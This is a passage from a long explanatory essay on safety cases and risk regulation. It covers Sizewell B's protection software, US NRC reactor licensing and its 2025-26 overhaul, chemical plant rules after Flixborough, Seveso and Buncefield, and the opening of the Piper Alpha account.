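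The engineers then decide what must happen in each fault. In a reactor, something has to stop the chain reaction, carry away the remaining heat and keep radioactive material contained. In the safety case, the engineers assign each job to particular equipment or people and make claims about them, such as that a pump will start 999 times out of 1,000. They need evidence for each claim, and someone has to keep testing the pump for the claim about it to stay true. Maintenance schedules, staffing levels and operating rules all come from the case. Under the guide, the case should also give an honest account of weak points and uncertainties, without piling one pessimistic assumption on another.

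The reviews that licensees now carry out every ten years began with the Magnox stations, Britain's first generation of power reactors. By 1980 their owners clearly meant to run them well beyond their expected life of 20 to 25 years, and the inspectorate wanted to know how they were ageing and what it would take to keep them safe. Bradwell, in Essex, had the first such review in 1987. The inspectorate's officials later said that these reviews had generally led to significant improvements. Sizewell B, the only pressurised water reactor in Britain's operating fleet, has had three reviews, and ONR (2025) assessed the third.

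### The computers at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, began generating in 1995. Its designers wanted to use computers in the protection system, which detects dangerous faults and shuts the reactor down. This raised the question of how to estimate the reliability of software, which safety cases for valves and pumps had largely avoided. Valves wear out, so engineers can estimate a valve's reliability from the records of similar valves. Software fails when it encounters a situation that its programmers got wrong, rather than through wear, and a new program has no record.

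The design had two systems. The primary one was computer-based and had to handle every fault in the design basis. It had four separate channels and started a shutdown if any two signalled for one. But extra channels give little protection against a programming error if all four run the same software, so the secondary system used no computers. It covered only the more likely faults.

The generating board's original aim for the primary system is usually quoted as no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. A system that fails exactly that often has a 1 per cent chance of getting through about 46,000 randomly chosen demands without a failure (0.9999⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01). Supporting the claim with 99 per cent confidence from testing alone therefore requires about 46,000 realistic simulated emergencies with no failures. A failure, or a change to the program, would strictly mean starting again. A claim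 of one failure in 1,000 demands needs about 4,600 tests.

The inspectorate also wanted other kinds of evidence, and published its requirements for the software, as a minister noted in Hansard's *Sizewell B*. Its approach had two parts, which its later guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008) calls "production excellence" and "confidence building". Production excellence means that the makers specified, wrote and tested the software to a high standard. For confidence building, people who did not write the software check the finished product.

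Westinghouse supplied the software, and Nuclear Electric, the state company that had taken over the station, reviewed it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes how analysts used a tool called MALPAS to compare the code mathematically with its specification. They did this after the code was written, and it is harder to prove things about a program that was not written with proof in mind. Other engineers checked that the chips in the reactor's computers held exactly the code that the analysts had examined. Testers also fed the system simulated faults.

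This evidence is hard to combine into a single number. Mathematical analysis can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification is right, and a mistake in the specification could also mislead the testers. Someone has to judge how far a good result from one part of the evidence makes up for doubts about another.

The inspectorate refused to allow fuel into the reactor until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system, according to Hansard (1990). It is usually said to have finally accepted a reliability of one failure in 1,000 demands for the computers, ten times worse than the original aim. The secondary system made this easier to accept. If a common fault happens once a year, and each system fails independently once in 1,000 demands, both fail together about once in a million years (0.001 × 0.001 a year). A single system that met the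 original aim would fail once in 10,000 years. For a fault that happens only once in 10,000 years, the computers alone reduce the rate to 1 in 10 million a year. Adding a second system built on a different principle therefore reduced the risk more than making the software ten times more reliable would have, provided the two systems share no hidden weakness.

### Who reads the safety case?

Safety cases like this one take specialists years to prepare. The Fingleton review found that they had grown so long, complex and technical that readers could no longer "see the wood for the trees". Companies overcomplicate their solutions to avoid a challenge from the regulator. They and some regulators then hire consultants to handle the paperwork, and the consultants have little reason to keep it short. One company told the review that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial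 time and money, partly because the regulator would not have liked it, but the regulator said that nobody had asked.

The review's fifth recommendation was that, by March 2026, companies and regulators should shorten safety cases, remove duplicated checks, and return the cases to "their original purpose as documents for use by the dutyholder to support operation". In the defence sector, the team responsible for the work should do most of the technical review, while a second group checks the process and examines only high-risk areas in detail.

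ONR answered in June 2026 with a new guide for inspectors that replaces two earlier ones, as it announced in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*. Inspectors should now expect a case to meet the needs of the company that owns it and is its main user, while still allowing for independent review. The people who will use a case should help prepare it, and it should leave out anything irrelevant to safety.

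ONR's draft revision of its Safety Assessment Principles takes the same approach. It is much shorter than the 2014 edition and says less about particular methods. ONR expects the depth of a case to match the hazard, so a small store of mildly radioactive waste should need far less argument than a reactor. ONR (2025) planned to publish the final version in summer 2026, but appears not to have done so by early December.

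There are good reasons to doubt how much this will achieve. Tim Kelly was already objecting to hundreds of pages of unexplained analysis in 2003, and one of the guides that ONR has just replaced had an appendix on common problems with safety cases. Fingleton blames fear of delay and weak financial incentives. If companies write for the regulator because they fear delay, another guide from the regulator may not change much. It will also be hard to tell whether the reset has worked, because Fingleton gives no figures on how much longer safety cases have become.

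The appeal to an "original purpose" also has weak historical support. At Hartlepool, the generating board agreed to write safety reports early because it wanted to know what the inspectors would object to. The company has always had its own use for a safety case because of operating rules, but the regulator has been a main reader for about fifty years.

Shortening a safety case also has risks. The person who needs the case most may be an engineer thirty years later who wants to know why a limit is 95 per cent, and the explanation may have been cut. Removing duplicated checks can save money, but a second technical review sometimes finds what the first one missed. Under Fingleton's plan for the defence sector, the later reviewers would also concentrate more on process, although the same report criticises the nuclear industry for putting process ahead of outcomes.

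The draft principles have a similar weakness. They replace ONR's specific principles for the graphite cores of advanced gas-cooled reactors with general ones about how materials behave. That suits new designs, many of which contain no graphite. But eight of the nine reactors that the UK government's *10th CNS UK national report* lists as operating are advanced gas-cooled reactors, and graphite cracking is one of the main limits on how long they can run. Inspectors can still apply the general principles to these cores and consult more detailed guides, but they will depend more on their own judgement.

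## How did the United States license reactors instead?

An American company also has to submit a long safety document before it may build or run a reactor. But federal regulations fix many of the tests in advance, so the company mostly shows that its design passes them. A British licensee also has to argue that its own tests are good enough. Since the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, has let companies use risk calculations to relax some requirements. The NRC is now rewriting its rules to allow much more use of these calculations, under an order President Trump signed in May 2025.

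### The safety analysis report

Under the traditional two-step procedure, the applicant first files a preliminary safety analysis report to get a construction permit. This report describes the site and the proposed design, and gives a first analysis of possible accidents. The applicant later files a final safety analysis report to get an operating licence. This second report covers the finished design and adds plans for testing, staffing and emergencies. The applicant also proposes technical specifications, which become part of the licence and limit how the plant may run, much as operating rules do in Britain. For example, they limit how long the plant may continue with a broken pump. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence, with one full report before construction.

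According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the preliminary report was meant to give regulators enough information early on to avoid time-consuming exchanges. Most of the rule on what the reports must contain dates from 1968, a few years before the dispute at Hartlepool led Britain to a similar arrangement.

NRC staff check the report against the General Design Criteria, 55 broad requirements from 1971. Criterion 35, for example, requires "abundant emergency core cooling". The Standard Review Plan, a manual for reviewers, contains more detailed tests. Its chapters follow those of the report, and each section lists what to examine, the acceptance criteria and the conclusion the reviewer should be able to reach. The plan is not law, but an applicant who departs from it has to identify each difference and explain why the alternative satisfies the regulations.

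### The limits on emergency cooling

If a large pipe breaks, a water-cooled reactor loses its coolant while the fuel is still giving off heat. Pumps must inject more water before the cladding, the zirconium alloy tubes that hold the fuel, becomes so brittle that it shatters. Engineers arguing from first principles would have to work out how hot the cladding can safely get, support that limit with experiments, and show that the pumps keep the cladding below it.

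American engineers can skip the first two steps because federal regulations set the limits. eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* limits the calculated temperature of the cladding to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and its oxidation to 17 per cent of its thickness at any point. The hydrogen that forms when hot metal reacts with water may not exceed 1 per cent of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it.

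The same regulation requires the applicant to analyse pipe breaks of many sizes and in many places, up to a complete break of the largest pipe. The applicant may use a model with pessimistic assumptions that the NRC specifies, or a realistic model with an allowance for uncertainty. In 2007 the operator of Palo Verde, in Arizona, reported a calculated peak temperature of 2,110°F for the worst break, 90°F below the limit. The operator did not have to show that a lower temperature would cost too much. An operator that finds an error that changes the calculated peak by more than 50°F must tell the NRC within 30 days.

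The cooling rule is largely prescriptive and largely deterministic. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines a deterministic approach as one that takes no account of how likely an accident is. The plant must survive the complete break of its largest pipe, however improbable that is.

With fixed limits, both the company and the reviewer know when the work is done, but the limits can fall behind the science. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) explains that the temperature and oxidation limits were proxies for whether the core could still be cooled. The NRC proposed replacing them in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) because researchers had found new ways for cladding to become brittle. In *Draft Final Rule* (2016), McCree asked the commissioners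 to approve the change, but the old limits were still in force in July 2026. In Britain, a licensee would have to consider such findings in its periodic review even if the law had not changed.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The cooling limits do not show how likely a pipe is to break, or whether some other failure is more dangerous. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of the total risk. His team used event trees to trace what happens after an initial failure, depending on whether each safety system works, and fault trees to estimate how often those systems fail. The technique became known as probabilistic risk assessment.

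The 1975 Reactor Safety Study analysed two plants and estimated that a reactor would melt its core about once in 20,000 years. Small leaks and human error contributed more to this figure than the large pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators. The study's public summary estimated that 100 reactors together were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people in an accident, with a chance of about one in a million a year.

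Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that the team had understated the uncertainty and missed ways one cause could disable several systems. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but agreed that the uncertainty was much larger than the study had suggested. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable.

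About ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. Operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. The study had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, above the large break. But its overall estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implied only about a 2 per cent chance of a melt in the roughly 400 reactor-years that American power reactors had run by then. One accident cannot disprove an estimate, but this one gave good reason to suspect that the estimate was too low.

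The NRC responded to Three Mile Island with a long list of detailed new requirements. Investigators also urged it to make more use of risk assessment, so the accident strengthened both approaches.

### The safety goals

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, under which nuclear plants should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risks that people already face. One goal covers immediate deaths among people living within a mile, and the other covers cancer deaths within ten miles. Accidents of all kinds killed about 5 Americans in 10,000 each year, and cancer about 2 in 1,000. The goals therefore come to

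0.0005 × 0.001 = 5 in 10 million a year for immediate death, and

0.002 × 0.001 = 2 in a million a year for cancer.

These are close to the 1 in a million that British regulators call broadly acceptable. The NRC uses its goals mainly to decide whether the whole industry needs a new rule.

Estimating deaths requires assumptions about things such as wind and evacuation, so engineers usually calculate only core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel. A frequency of 1 in 10,000 meets the cancer goal if an accident gives the average neighbour no more than a 2 per cent chance of fatal cancer (0.0001 × 0.02 = 2 in a million). A second measure, large early release frequency, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

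In 1995 the commissioners adopted a policy of using risk assessment to complement the deterministic rules in all their regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) also records that they wanted to remove unnecessary conservatism from existing requirements.

They could use it to support new requirements too, but an older rule on "backfitting" makes this harder. The NRC must secure adequate protection of the public regardless of cost. Beyond that, it normally has to show that a new requirement for an existing plant would improve safety substantially, and by enough to justify its cost. The burden of justification therefore usually falls on the regulator, whereas in Britain it falls on the company that wants to leave a precaution out.

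### Testing a change to a plant

The NRC first issued Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998 and published its third revision in 2018. The guide applies when an operator wants to change the requirements and commitments its licence is based on. The operator calculates how much the change would add to core damage frequency.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | What the NRC does |
|---|---|
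| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change, normally without asking for the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower, and the operator has to meet both sets.

A hypothetical plant has two diesel generators that supply electricity when outside power fails. Its licence lets the reactor run for up to 3 days with one diesel under repair. The owner wants to extend this limit to 14 days so that it can overhaul the diesels without shutting down the reactor. It expects each diesel to be out of service for 11 more days a year, or 22 more days for the pair (0.06 of a year).

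Outside power fails about once in 50 years. Each diesel has a 5 per cent chance of failing when needed. If neither works, there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody restores power before the fuel is damaged. The core damage frequency from this cause is

- with both diesels available, 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5 in a million a year;
- with one diesel out of service, 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 100 in a million a year.

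The longer overhauls therefore add 95 in a million for 0.06 of the year, or about 6 in a million over the whole year (0.06 × 95). This increase falls in the middle row of the table. If the plant's total was 40 in a million, it rises to 46, well below the limit of 100, so the NRC would consider the request.

The NRC might still refuse, because its guidance has four other principles. The change must comply with existing regulations unless the operator explicitly asks for an exemption, and the operator must monitor the results. The change must also preserve sufficient safety margins and "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that one mistake does not lead to disaster. During an overhaul, this plant would depend on a single diesel, which is a weakness whatever the calculated risk.

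If the owner brings in a portable generator with a 10 per cent chance of failure for each overhaul, the frequency during an overhaul falls to 10 in a million, and the yearly increase falls to 0.3 in a million (0.06 × 5). The change is now in the top row, and the plant again has a second source of emergency power. These calculations also hold only if the failures are independent.

A low risk figure can therefore justify a longer repair time or fewer tests, and can support a request for an exemption, but it cannot by itself override a regulation or make up for a missing layer of protection. An operator also may not offset a higher risk from fairly common events against a lower risk from rare ones such as earthquakes. The NRC thought it could, in theory, have been more generous, but chose not to be because the calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging.

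### Part 53

Rules about zirconium cladding and broken water pipes make little sense for a reactor cooled by molten salt or gas. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that would suit any reactor technology. The result, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Applicants can still use the older licensing routes instead.

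Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that applicants under Part 53 propose their own total risk measures and targets. Risk assessment becomes central to deciding which equipment matters most for safety and to planning for emergencies and security. This brings American licensing closer to a British safety case, since applicants have to justify their measures and targets as well as show that the reactor meets them.

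Earlier drafts of Part 53 drew opposite complaints. In *Comments on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Part 53 Preliminary Proposed Rule Language* (2022), Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the NRC's health measures "crude and archaic" because they overlook the greater effect of radiation on disadvantaged groups. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, thought the proposed rule was too inflexible for any to be built.

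### The rewriting of the rules

Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. It also required the NRC to decide on reactor licences within 18 months, as NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reported. The largest proposal so far came in July 2026, and the NRC estimates in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* that it would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion.

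Applicants could propose alternatives to fixed limits, and could depart from the General Design Criteria, without seeking a formal exemption, but they would still have to justify each departure. Operators could also use risk figures to show that some changes need no prior approval, provided the increase in core damage frequency was below 5 in 10 million a year, half the top-row limit in the table. The diesel owner would still need permission, because the repair time is part of its licence.

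Draft guidance would also base the analysis of each initial failure on how often it is expected. Designers would use traditional pessimistic methods for failures expected at least once in 10,000 years, and realistic methods for rarer ones expected at least once in a million years. They could generally ignore anything rarer than that. In Britain, the pessimistic analysis usually extends to equipment failures expected once in 100,000 years, though the NRC would use a cautious estimate of each frequency.

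The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's own panel of outside experts, supports the proposal in general. But in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the committee warns that the proposal's breadth and speed could produce contradictions, and that removing prescriptive rules could create new dangers. It also questions the draft guidance's assumption that a plant has enough defence in depth if it complies with the older regulations. Regulators based those rules on experience with water-cooled reactors, so a new type of reactor could comply with all of them and still have a weakness they do not cover.

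A separate proposal would drop the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and rely on explicit limits. Lyman said in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) that this would expose people to more radiation to save the industry money. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, denied that it would lower safety standards and did not expect existing reactors to change much. If Nieh is right about existing reactors, most of the savings and any extra exposure would come from new reactors, whose designers could use less shielding. Lyman's objection is strong in principle because, according to Lyman, the NRC still accepts that no dose is entirely safe.

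The NRC has finished only part of the work. In October it issued a final rule that lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that new procedures for contested licence hearings apply from 3 December. The commissioners aim to consider a final version of the large July proposal around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes further changes from September, including less demanding reporting duties and earthquake requirements that vary with risk.

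Judging an applicant's own safety test takes more expertise than checking a temperature against 2,200°F, and the NRC is losing experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "interns and fellows" would replace some of the agency's most senior people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC also plans to limit the advisory committee to legally required reviews and "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* gives a start date of 1 February 2027, unless significant objections arrive by 17 December.

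## What changed for chemical plants after Flixborough and Seveso?

In the early 1970s a British company could build a large chemical plant without first explaining to a safety regulator what might go wrong there. By the end of the 1980s the operators of the most dangerous plants had to write a safety report, the chemical industry's equivalent of a safety case. *Major Hazards*, by the HSE official Williams (1992), records that British factory inspectors had worried about these plants since the 1960s. The law changed only after the accidents at Flixborough and Seveso.

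### Flixborough and Seveso

Nypro's works at Flixborough, near Scunthorpe, made an ingredient of nylon. In one part of the plant, cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed through a chain of six reactors under pressure at 155°C. On 27 March 1974 the fifth reactor began to leak from a crack about six feet long. Managers decided to remove the reactor and run a temporary pipe from the fourth to the sixth.

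*The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the official inquiry's report, explains how this went wrong. The staff checked that a straight pipe of the right width would hold the pressure, but the pipe they needed had two bends, because each reactor stood lower than the one before. It also hung between two flexible bellows, which the pressure pushed apart with a force of about 38 tonnes. Nobody calculated whether the assembly could withstand this force, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The post of works engineer was vacant, and the senior managers were chemical engineers who thought the job was routine plumbing.

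The pipe lasted two months before it gave way on Saturday 1 June, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud that exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged nearly 2,000 buildings outside the works. It would have killed many more on a weekday.

Nobody who designed the Flixborough plant had foreseen that a disaster could happen in an instant. The existing controls were also weak. Local authorities were supposed to license the storage of flammable liquids, but Nypro stored about 434,000 gallons with licences for only 8,500. The missing licences did not contribute to the explosion, but they showed how little the authorities knew about what was on the site.

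In July 1976 a reaction ran out of control at a chemical works near Seveso, north of Milan, and released a cloud containing dioxin. Nobody died, but the cloud contaminated almost 2,000 hectares and led to the death or slaughter of more than 70,000 animals. The dioxin was an unwanted by-product that formed in much larger amounts when the reaction overheated, so a list of what the company bought and sold would not have revealed the danger. People living nearby did not know about it, and the authorities took more than two weeks to start evacuating them.

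### The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards

The Flixborough inquiry thought that such a combination of errors was very unlikely to happen again, and found no unacceptable risk in the plant as first built. The government was less sure that the problem was limited to one pipe. On the day he appointed the inquiry, the employment secretary, Michael Foot, had also announced an expert committee on large plants in general. This became the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, which published three reports between 1976 and 1984.

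Its first report set out a three-part strategy. The authorities would identify dangerous sites by making companies declare any listed substance they held above a certain quantity. The companies would then work out what accidents could happen and control the risks. Because some accidents would happen anyway, planners would keep housing away from the sites, and companies and local authorities would prepare for emergencies and tell the neighbours what to do.

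In its 1979 report, the committee preferred "supervised self-regulation" to licensing of the kind used in the nuclear industry. According to Cullen, it thought that strict licensing tended to shift responsibility away from the operator and discourage innovation. Fingleton's later complaint that nuclear companies write safety cases for the regulator gives this argument some support. There is very little support for it in the Flixborough case, where the licensing of flammable liquids failed because hardly anyone applied it, and there is no sign that relying on a licence made Nypro less careful.

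In 1982, regulations put the first part of the strategy into law by requiring companies to notify HSE of their dangerous substances. The next set HSE planned would have required any company holding at least ten times the notifiable quantity to survey its hazards and send HSE the results. HSE dropped that plan because the European Community was preparing a similar law.

### The first Seveso directive

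The Commission of the European Communities' *Proposal for a Council Directive on the major accident hazards* (1979) reviewed the laws of the nine member states. Several already required permits for dangerous factories, and the Belgian and French systems dated back to a Napoleonic decree of 1810. But most of these laws dealt with pollution or working conditions during normal operation. The Netherlands had gone furthest on accidents, making safety reports compulsory from 1977. The Commission also worried that companies in countries with strict rules would have higher costs than competitors elsewhere.

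Governments agreed on the outline within a year, but spent another 18 months negotiating a country's obligations to its neighbours. According to the Institute for European Environmental Policy's history, *Major-accident hazards (COMAH)* (2012), France feared that a duty to consult neighbouring countries would set a precedent for its nuclear power stations. Britain would have preferred to leave out the environment and cover only direct dangers to people.

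The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 24 June 1982 on the major-accident hazards* (1982) created two levels of duty. Every manufacturer it covered had to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, and be ready to prove to the authorities at any time that it had identified the hazards and adopted suitable precautions. A manufacturer with larger quantities of the most dangerous substances also had to send the authorities a detailed notification, including the forms those substances might turn into under foreseeable abnormal conditions, which had been the problem at Seveso. The directive did not apply to nuclear sites, military sites or mineral extraction, so it did not cover offshore oil platforms.

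Manufacturers also had to revise their precautions when they made a change that could seriously affect the risk of a major accident. Installing the Flixborough pipe was such a change, but Nypro's managers did not think it was significant, so they might well have ignored this duty too. The duty works only if a company has someone competent to recognise a dangerous modification, and Nypro had no such person at the time.

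### The British safety report

Britain carried out the directive through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984. The manufacturer's safety report had to describe

- the dangerous substances and the installation;
- the system for managing the site;
- the major accidents that could happen;
- the measures to prevent them, control them and limit the harm.

Williams recalls that industry argued with HSE about how much detail to include in the reports and whether to calculate the probability of accidents. Companies also wanted to know whether they would have to fit new safety devices to old plants if a report revealed a risk. This question was awkward because a company that expected to pay heavily to fix each weakness it reported would have a reason to report fewer.

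HSE commented on reports that seemed inadequate, but Mansfield stresses in *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases* that nobody treated its silence as acceptance. Existing plants kept running in the meantime, and the directive gave them until July 1989 to supply the full information.

### From lists of chemicals to management

The Community twice amended the directive after disasters outside its borders. In December 1984 methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed at least 3,000 people. A 1987 amendment lowered the quantities at which the rules applied to methyl isocyanate and several other chemicals. In November 1986 a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel, Switzerland, polluted the Rhine, and a 1988 amendment extended the rules to many more warehouses.

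Longer lists could not deal with bad management. Before proposing a new directive in 1994, the Commission analysed 130 major accidents since 1982 and judged that existing knowledge and proper management could have prevented 95 per cent of them. Such judgements are easier with hindsight, and Williams wrote in 1992 that countries were thought to be leaving many accidents unreported. Still, the finding fits Flixborough, where the bellows manufacturer's guide clearly explained why the arrangement was unsafe.

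The new directive, Seveso II, followed in December 1996. It relied more on general categories, such as "toxic" or "highly flammable", so that it would cover a new chemical as soon as officials had classified it. Every site it covered needed a policy for preventing major accidents. Sites with larger quantities of dangerous substances also had to show in their safety reports that they had a working safety management system. Governments had to inspect sites, consider accident risks in planning decisions, and shut any site whose precautions were seriously deficient.

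Companies met their obligations faster than the authorities did. By 2002, according to IEEP, 93 per cent of the larger sites had sent in a safety report, but only about a third had an external emergency plan, which the authorities had to write. The share with an external plan reached 91 per cent in 2008.

Britain implemented Seveso II through the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999 (COMAH), which made the environment agencies joint regulators with HSE. The European Union widened the rules in 2003, after a cyanide spill in Romania and explosions at a Dutch fireworks store and a French fertiliser plant. Seveso III, adopted in 2012, mainly brought the lists of covered chemicals into line with a new international classification system and gave the public better access to information. Seveso III and new British regulations took effect on 1 June 2015.

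### How a site gets into the upper tier

Sites fall into a lower or upper tier depending on how much of each dangerous substance they hold. Only upper-tier sites need a safety report. The upper-tier threshold is 25 tonnes for chlorine but 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate, the chemical that escaped at Bhopal.

A site with several substances may be dangerous even if it does not reach the threshold for any of them. The operator therefore divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds up the results. If the total is 1 or more, the site is in the upper tier. For example, an invented fuel depot holds liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and petrol:

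| Substance | Quantity held | Upper-tier threshold | Quantity ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPG | 120 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 0.6 |
| Petrol | 12,500 tonnes | 25,000 tonnes | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 1.1 |

The depot needs a safety report. The operator calculates separate totals for fire and explosion, poisoning, and environmental harm, so a small stock of a non-flammable poisonous gas would not add to the 1.1.

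If the depot cut its LPG to 95 tonnes, the total would fall to 0.975 and the depot would drop to the lower tier. A fire would then be somewhat smaller, but smaller stocks may mean more tanker deliveries. Wilkinson wrote in 2002 that some operators, while preparing their COMAH reports, had found they could hold less of a dangerous substance, and counted this as a benefit of the analysis. Some may simply have wanted to avoid the upper tier.

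### Examined, but not accepted

As they stood in November 2023, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) required an upper-tier operator to demonstrate in its safety report that it had

- a prevention policy and a safety management system in effect;
- identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them;
- made the plant adequately safe and reliable in its design, construction, operation and maintenance;
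- prepared an internal emergency plan.

The report must also give the authorities enough information to decide what others may build nearby. The operator must review it at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or before a significant modification.

The regulators examine the report and send the operator their conclusions. An existing site may operate during the examination. The operator of a new site may not start construction until it has received the conclusions on the report for that stage, and the same rule applies again before the site starts operating. The same applies to modifications that change the stock of dangerous substances.

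This lets the regulators object before construction starts, but it is still not a licence, because the operator has to wait for their conclusions but does not need their approval. If they find the precautions seriously deficient, they have to prohibit the operation. If they find lesser faults, the operator may go ahead while it disputes or corrects them, and it remains responsible for the plant either way.

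### Buncefield

At about six in the morning on Sunday 11 December 2005, a cloud of petrol vapour exploded at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. The explosion injured 43 people and started a fire that burned for days, but nobody died. Buncefield was an upper-tier site, so its operator had to have a safety report.

A pipeline had been filling a tank with petrol overnight. The gauge stuck, so the control room did not see the level rising, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow when the tank was full did not work. Nobody had maintained either device properly. The regulators reported in 2011 that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. A company can describe both devices accurately in its safety report while neither is reliable, and an inspector will discover this only by checking them on site. Wilkinson had already warned that conditions on an installation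 often differ from those in its safety case.

Companies and regulators had also prepared for the possibility that a petrol leak at such a depot might cause a large fire, but not a violent explosion in the open air. They held this view even after Flixborough because Nypro's cyclohexane was far above its normal boiling point and turned to vapour as it escaped, whereas the petrol at Buncefield was cold. But the petrol broke into droplets as it poured down the side of the tank, which helped it to evaporate. Overflowing petrol tanks had caused similar explosions at Newark, New Jersey, in 1983 and at Naples in 1985, so a search of accident records would have revealed the danger.

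The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board sensibly recommended that operators and regulators identify all the major incidents they could foresee, but the 1999 regulations already depended on operators doing so. The harder problem is that operators and regulators may share a mistaken belief about what is possible, in which case having the regulator review the operator's assessment does not help much.

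The explosion also wrecked offices and warehouses on a neighbouring business estate, which were almost empty because it was early on a Sunday. In *Recommendations on land use*, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board called for planning decisions around hazardous sites to be more closely integrated with the COMAH regulations. But when Britain replaced those regulations in 2015, it again left land-use planning to separate legislation, as HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* explains.

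## What did the Piper Alpha inquiry recommend, and what did the 1992 regulations require?

Operators of large chemical plants had to write safety reports from 1984, but that law did not apply at sea. Mansfield pointed out that an offshore platform could handle similar fuels at similar or higher pressures, on a structure often smaller than a football field where the crew also slept. Platform operators did not have to make a comparable case until after Piper Alpha, about 110 miles from Aberdeen, was destroyed in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster led to the offshore safety case.

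### The night of 6 July 1988

Occidental Petroleum operated Piper Alpha and led the group that owned it. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a liquid of light hydrocarbons such as propane. On 6 July, pump A was out of service for maintenance. A contractor had also removed its relief valve for testing and closed the pipe with a blind flange, a metal plate that was hard to see from the pump.

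The platform used a permit-to-work system, in which written permits are meant to stop anyone from starting equipment that someone else is working on. CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of Cullen's findings by an American engineering body, explains how the system failed. Pump A and the valve had separate permits, with no cross-reference between them. The valve was not ready by the end of the shift, so the contractor's supervisor suspended its permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff. Nobody mentioned the valve at the handover. That evening the other pump failed, and the night crew, who knew only about the pump's permit, started pump A to keep production going.

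Condensate most likely leaked from the flange and exploded. Cullen thought that as little as 30 kg had escaped, over about 30 seconds, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*. The explanation is not certain because most of the physical evidence was lost and none of the platform's senior managers survived. The technician who had fitted the flange also died. The Herald reported that the contractor's lawyer told the inquiry the truth about the flange might never be known.

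The first explosion started an oil fire, and oil from neighbouring platforms then fed it through the connecting pipelines. Managers on those platforms knew that something was wrong but expected an instruction to shut down if it was serious. The explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications, and the managers took between 30 and 60 minutes to shut down. About 20 minutes after the fire started, it burned through a riser, the pipe that carried gas from the Tartan platform's line up from the seabed. At its height the fire was burning gas as fast as the whole United Kingdom normally did. An earlier shutdown would have reduced the oil fire, but the gas lines were so long and wide that emptying them would have taken days.

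The fire pumps did not start. The crew had switched them to manual control because divers were in the water, and nobody could reach the pumps after the explosion. Even with the pumps running, many of the sprinklers would not have worked. Tests in May had found about half of the heads in the worst-hit module blocked.

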